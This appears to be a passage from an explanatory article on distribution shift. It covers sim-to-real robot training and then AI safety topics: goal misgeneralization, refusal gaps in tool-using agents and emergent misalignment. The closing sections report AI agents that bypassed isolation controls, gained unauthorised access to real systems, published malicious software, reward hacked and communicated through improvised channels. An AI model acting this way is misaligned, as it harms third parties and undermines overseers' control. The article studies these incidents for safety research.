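The simulated tests used the manually chosen ranges, so they were in-distribution for the third policy. It scored slightly better in simulation than the policy with automatic ranges but did far worse on the physical hand. As with the tumour classifiers tested in a new hospital, performance on familiar data poorly predicted which model would work elsewhere. The 2018 policy also did much worse a year later, presumably because the researchers had since modified the hand and the simulator.

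For the Rubik's cube, an ordinary solving program chose the moves and the policy only had to carry them out. Using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face, the best policy succeeded in 6 of 10 trials on a scramble needing 15 quarter turns, but in only 2 of 10 on one needing 26, about the hardest possible. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and 0%. OpenAI says in its announcement that it solved the cube in simulation in July 2017 but a year later could only manipulate a block on the robot.

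The networks that interpreted the camera images depended heavily on randomization too. Without it, the average error in the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With it, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

Later work still uses these experiments' methods. *ADEPT* (2026), for example, also widens its ranges as the success rate rises, with object masses of up to three times the standard value.

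### Measuring the robot and adapting to it

Instead of covering many possible robots, researchers can fit the simulator to the one they have, which is called system identification. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, then adjusted the simulator until the joint positions matched as closely as possible. But fitting can only correct what the simulator can represent. If it models fingertips as rigid, for example, adjusting the friction won't make them soft. The measurements also go out of date when parts wear or someone repairs the robot.

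Fitting and randomization therefore work well together. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important properties first and then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty.

A controller can also adapt while it is running. OpenAI's 2018 policy had a memory, so it could infer some of the block's properties from its recent movement. After five seconds of simulated handling, the contents of the memory were enough to determine whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. On the physical hand, policies without memory achieved medians of only 3 to 3.5 rotations, compared with 13 for the policy with memory. This form of adaptation leaves the network's weights unchanged, unlike the test-time adaptation methods for image classifiers.

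Other methods estimate the disturbance explicitly or continue training on the robot. In *PACE* (2026), a four-legged robot's controller updates its estimate of outside disturbances every three milliseconds. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) keeps updating the policy on the real robot, with safeguards against dangerous actions and against forgetting what it learned in simulation.

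### When the ranges are too wide

A policy trained on very different conditions may learn to be cautious in all of them. Suppose a walking robot can choose among three speeds, and faster walking needs a floor with more friction. It scores its speed in metres per second if it stays upright and −2 if it falls. The real floor has a friction of 0.7, but training draws friction evenly from either a narrow or a wide range:

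| Speed | Friction needed | Average score, range 0.6–0.8 | Average score, range 0.2–1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

With the wide range, the slowest speed is best, so the robot walks at a third of the speed that the real floor allows. The narrow range gives the fastest speed, but that robot would fall on a wet floor with a friction of 0.3. If the robot could adjust its speed to the friction it senses, its average score over the wide range would rise from 0.5 to 1.2. Adaptation can thus prevent much of the performance loss that wide ranges cause.

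*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured this trade-off in how closely a humanoid robot followed a commanded forward speed. The error was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. The best ranges for one robot and task may not suit another.

### Random disturbances and chosen ones

Domain randomization minimizes the average loss. A stricter approach minimizes the worst loss over all the settings considered possible, much as adversarial training does for classifiers. The two approaches can favour different behaviour even when they consider the same settings. If 90% of floors in the walking example have a friction of 0.7 and 10% have 0.3, the fastest speed has the best average score (1.15), but only the slowest speed avoids a fall on every floor.

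*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second network learns to choose the disturbances while the robot learns to withstand them. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite work by Pinto and colleagues in which adversarial training also helped policies transfer to physical robots.

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) shows why training with random disturbances may not be enough. Researchers trained a four-legged robot's controller with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger pushes than a controller trained without them, but still failed when an adversary chose the pushes within the same 100-newton limit. Random sampling rarely produces the most harmful sequence of pushes, just as random noise rarely changes an image in the direction that fools a classifier. Further training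 on the adversary's attacks made a controller more robust.

This is a reason to combine the two methods, but it doesn't show which works better on hardware. Finding that out would require testing both on the same physical robot, under ordinary and adversarially chosen disturbances.

### Recent results on hardware

Training a walking robot no longer takes the hundreds of machines that OpenAI used for its robotic hand. *PACE* simulated 4,096 environments at once on a single consumer graphics card. The controller trained only on flat ground, but *PACE* reports that the physical robot also walked steadily over height changes that the randomization had not included.

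Much of the recent work on handling objects uses vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return movements. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, trained one such model entirely on simulated demonstrations and ran more than 10,000 trials on physical robots. The real trials varied the tablecloth, lighting, objects, clutter and object positions. This table averages the success rates over five tasks, such as stacking bowls and pressing a bell:

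| What training randomized | New simulated conditions | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Clutter on the table | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |

Changes in geometry helped more than changes in appearance, whereas textures had been crucial in Tobin and colleagues' work. This may be because the newer model started from networks pretrained on large image collections and so already coped better with unfamiliar textures. The ranking could also depend on how accurately the simulator matched this particular table and camera.

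The averages hide large differences between tasks. With everything randomized, the model hit a block with a hammer in 49% of simulated trials but only 11.5% of real ones. It stacked bowls in 65% of simulated trials and 63% of real ones. Jin and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised the average success rate in real trials from 5.6% to 33.4%, and adding randomization raised it to 42.8%.

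More varied training scenes also helped in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026). A policy trained on three hand-built scenes succeeded 96.7% of the time in those scenes but only 35% to 38% of the time in other simulated ones. A policy trained on 100 scenes reached 79.8% in simulation. On a physical robot, success rose from 21.7% before this training to 75% after it, with 120 trials of each policy.

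Simulated data can also supplement real demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026) reports a study by Maddukuri and colleagues in which adding simulated data improved real-world performance by 38% on average. The best policies could still distinguish simulated inputs from real ones, which fits the earlier finding that forcing features to match across two settings can remove information a model needs.

### Few trials and selected tasks

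Most hardware studies are far smaller than Jin and colleagues'. Two successes in ten trials, as on OpenAI's hardest scramble, are compatible with a true success rate between about 3% and 56%. In *VLaRL* (2026), corrections learned in simulation raised a model's success with unfamiliar objects from 16 to 23 of 40 trials when pushing blocks. When stacking cups, its success rose from 22 to 25 of 40 trials, which could easily be due to chance.

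The choice of task matters at least as much. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports an average success rate of 98.7% on a simulated benchmark, while *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports 35% on a physical robot after training only on simulated demonstrations. The models and tasks differ, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure the reality gap. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning* notes that success rates above 90% from training directly on real robots usually come from narrowly defined settings.

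Even a shared set of physical tasks may be too small to measure a drop precisely. On *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), the model ACT succeeded in 9 of 50 trials under familiar conditions and 3 of 40 under shifted ones. The shifted test also left out two of the ten tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

Demonstrations are even weaker evidence, because researchers can choose which ones to show. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on their robot hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked it with a toy giraffe. The hand had not been trained under any of these conditions, but it could still turn the cube's faces several times in each. However, the researchers did not measure how often it failed.

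## Distribution shift in AI safety research

When a robot or software agent fails under distribution shift, it acts on its mistakes rather than only returning a wrong label, as a classifier does. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether a system detects unfamiliar situations and whether it still does what its designers wanted in them.

### Two research agendas

Amodei, Olah and colleagues raised the problem of distribution shift in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents. For example, a cleaning robot that learned to use harsh products in factories could do a lot of harm with them in an office, or might try to wash the office pets. The researchers wanted a model in a new setting to perform well often, and to detect when it was performing badly so that it could act conservatively or ask a person.

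"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training on several distributions and estimating a model's error from unlabelled data. It also suggested that an agent could gather information when unsure, for instance by moving closer to someone it can't hear. As a first experiment, it proposed building a speech recogniser whose confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech, even if its transcriptions get worse.

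Later tests of the first two proposals had mixed results. Training in varied simulators helped robots, but on the DomainBed benchmark, no method for learning from several sources clearly beat ERM. Error estimates work for many shifts but can fail when a spurious feature makes a model confidently wrong. Fixed sets of images can't test an agent's response to uncertainty, because they don't let it act. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small simulated worlds for several safety problems, including a difference between the training and test environments.

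Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, put more weight on rare and extreme events. For example, a driving system has to recognise a stop sign on an LED display but disregard one printed on a shirt. They asked for harder benchmarks, better anomaly detection, and models that adapt in use without learning from poisoned data. Sheng and colleagues later found that adversarial images in the input stream can reduce an adapting model's accuracy on clean images.

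Hendrycks and colleagues also hoped to unify adversarial robustness with robustness to unusual events, since a system built for the worst case might also handle unusual events that arise by chance. Later evidence only partly supports this. Adversarial training with small perturbations improved performance on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but Moayeri and colleagues found that it often made networks rely more on backgrounds.

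### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

The 2021 agenda also mentions "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but picks the wrong destination. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) separated such errors from failures of competence, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something its designers did not intend.

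Their main experiment used CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Nothing else gives any reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it often. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

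Training rewards cannot separate the two aims, because in every training level the agent reaches the coin exactly when it reaches the right end. Any sequence of actions therefore earns the same reward whichever of the two the designers had in mind. Here are the average rewards for two agents that always survive, assuming that the one heading for the end hits a moved coin by accident 55% of the time:

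| Agent goes to | Coin always at the end | Coin moved in 2% of levels | Coin moved in every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The right end | 10 | 9.91 | 5.5 |

When different goals earn nearly the same reward in training, which one an agent learns depends on what the network learns most easily. In the game CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels makes a difference of less than 1% in reward, but Langosco and colleagues found that it greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A few exceptions are not always enough, however. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training.

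The right end of the level resembles a spurious feature in classification, such as the water behind a waterbird. It predicts success in training, it may be easier to learn than the intended rule, and training examples that break the correlation reduce reliance on it. But a classifier that relies on the background gives one wrong answer per image, while an agent can competently take a long series of actions that make things worse.

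In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues give the example of an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, although doing nothing would usually have scored about zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that improving an agent's ability to plan may reduce failures of competence but make goal misgeneralization worse.

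### Whether the agent has an aim at all

Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent's aim as "move right", but "run to the wall" would also fit most of its behaviour. To test this, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. But the critic, a component that predicts future reward and guides training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The agent's behaviour and its critic therefore suggest different aims.

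Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward, and the other is that it was a "device", following a fixed rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the intended reward is low and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

In a small grid world, this calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 6.7% for one that got stuck. But the result depends on which goals the researchers consider possible beforehand, and it soon becomes intractable to compute in larger environments.

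Shah and colleagues require only that the model behave consistently with some goal and still be able to do the intended task. The model need not represent the goal internally or desire anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that different attributions of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact about which is right.

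*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing an agent's intentions by intervention. If an agent runs to the end of a level to get the coin, it should behave differently when the coin is guaranteed anyway. The ordinary CoinRun agent doesn't, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. This is better evidence that the agent lacked that aim than that it had a different one, since a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles explains its behaviour as well as an aim of reaching the end does. The difference between a habit and an aim would matter more for an agent that could find new ways to reach the same goal, which CoinRun gives little chance to do.

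### Safety training in conversation and with tools

The same ambiguity can arise in a language model's prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of a dialogue that requests the values of two unknown variables and then computes an expression. When given 6 + 2 to evaluate, Gopher first responded, "What's 6?" The examples fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "always ask something first".

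Safety training raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Developers mostly train and test refusals in conversation, but many models now operate tools, such as programs that send email or change files. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested harmful requests in plain chat and in two versions that gave the model tools. Models refused 44% to 76% of the chat requests but often did not refuse similar requests when they had tools. An internal signal associated with refusal explained only part of the difference.

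*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training on text does not directly control which tools a model uses or how. But some of its effects carry over to tool use. In *AgentAlign* (2025), models refused 58.2% to 96.4% of malicious requests in one tool-use test before any safety training for agents. Most of those requests sought harmful information and came from existing safety questions, so they probably resembled the conversations used in training. Refusals rose further after training on agent tasks, reaching 98.2% for two of the models.

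These results are consistent with a distribution shift between conversation and tool use. However, the requests were also worded somewhat differently, and models that accept a quarter or more of harmful requests in chat have a problem even in that familiar setting.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Models can also generalise too broadly from their training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) analyse emergent misalignment, an effect they first reported in 2025. After they fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, the models behaved badly on questions unrelated to coding, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved.

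In the control experiments summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect, so the flawed code alone is not enough to cause it. As in CoinRun, the training examples fit both a narrow rule (write bad code in this setting) and a broad one (behave badly). *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that models learn the broad rule because it is easier to find during training.

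Replications have given very different results. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only two of 12 open models, both very large, showed the effect consistently across training runs with insecure code. Llama-3.3-70B showed no consistent effect. But when *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. This may be because financial advice is more like ordinary conversation than code is, though the two studies also trained and tested the model differently.

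Small details of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, so the choice of test questions can also change how serious it looks.

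A remedy for misalignment that works on some prompts may not work on others. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests. The misalignment still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training data. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the remedies also reduced the misalignment on those prompts but did not remove it.

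### Tests and deployment as two distributions

More safety tests of the same kind won't show how a model behaves on the different inputs it gets in use. Ben-David and colleagues' bound implies that the easier it is to tell test inputs from inputs in use, the less a good test result guarantees.

A model can behave differently in use without planning to deceive anyone. Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved well on general questions because their later training had covered such questions. A model may also treat a real situation as a test, as happened in several cases in 2026.

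Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' task was to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The three models involved reacted differently when there were signs that their targets were real:

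| Model | Runs | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that the system was real but continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had written in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it took the calendar date of 2026 as evidence that the environment was staged. A model might treat any date after its training data ends as suspicious, which would make the error partly a result of the model's age, but Anthropic does not offer that explanation.

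We can read these incidents as distribution shift, because in most such tests everything a model can reach is part of the exercise, but here the models could also reach systems outside it. Anthropic instead considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompt was false and a model that believed the prompt had reason to treat the targets as simulated. This explains Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, since it continued after recognising that the system was real, although in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

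### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models and data, while looking for solutions to their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exchanged information on an improvised message board. The report states that this board took the models outside their usual training distribution, in which agents communicate through a tool provided for that purpose.

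The same report contains strong evidence for another explanation, reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. During training, one agent had exploited a flaw to copy the reference answer, and others had received rewards after probing parts of their environment that were supposed to be off limits. In rare cases, agents had learned to use improvised communication channels. Much of the unwanted behaviour was already present in training, which had sometimes rewarded it. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent learned the wrong aim even though the reward was correct.

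Task difficulty also mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to use the board. Both findings are consistent with agents persisting on tasks they could not solve as intended, whether or not the setting was unfamiliar.

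The test conditions also differed from ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments on the same test, using the software and instructions from OpenAI's products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the risk in ordinary use is lower than in the incident, though the estimate is OpenAI's own, and customers' tasks may differ from the test in other ways.

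Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so their analysis offers little independent check on what the models had learned earlier. To separate the effect of distribution shift from that of reward hacking, researchers would need to train a comparable model without the rewarded exploits, then give it the same unsolved tasks and access to a similar message board in a securely isolated environment.
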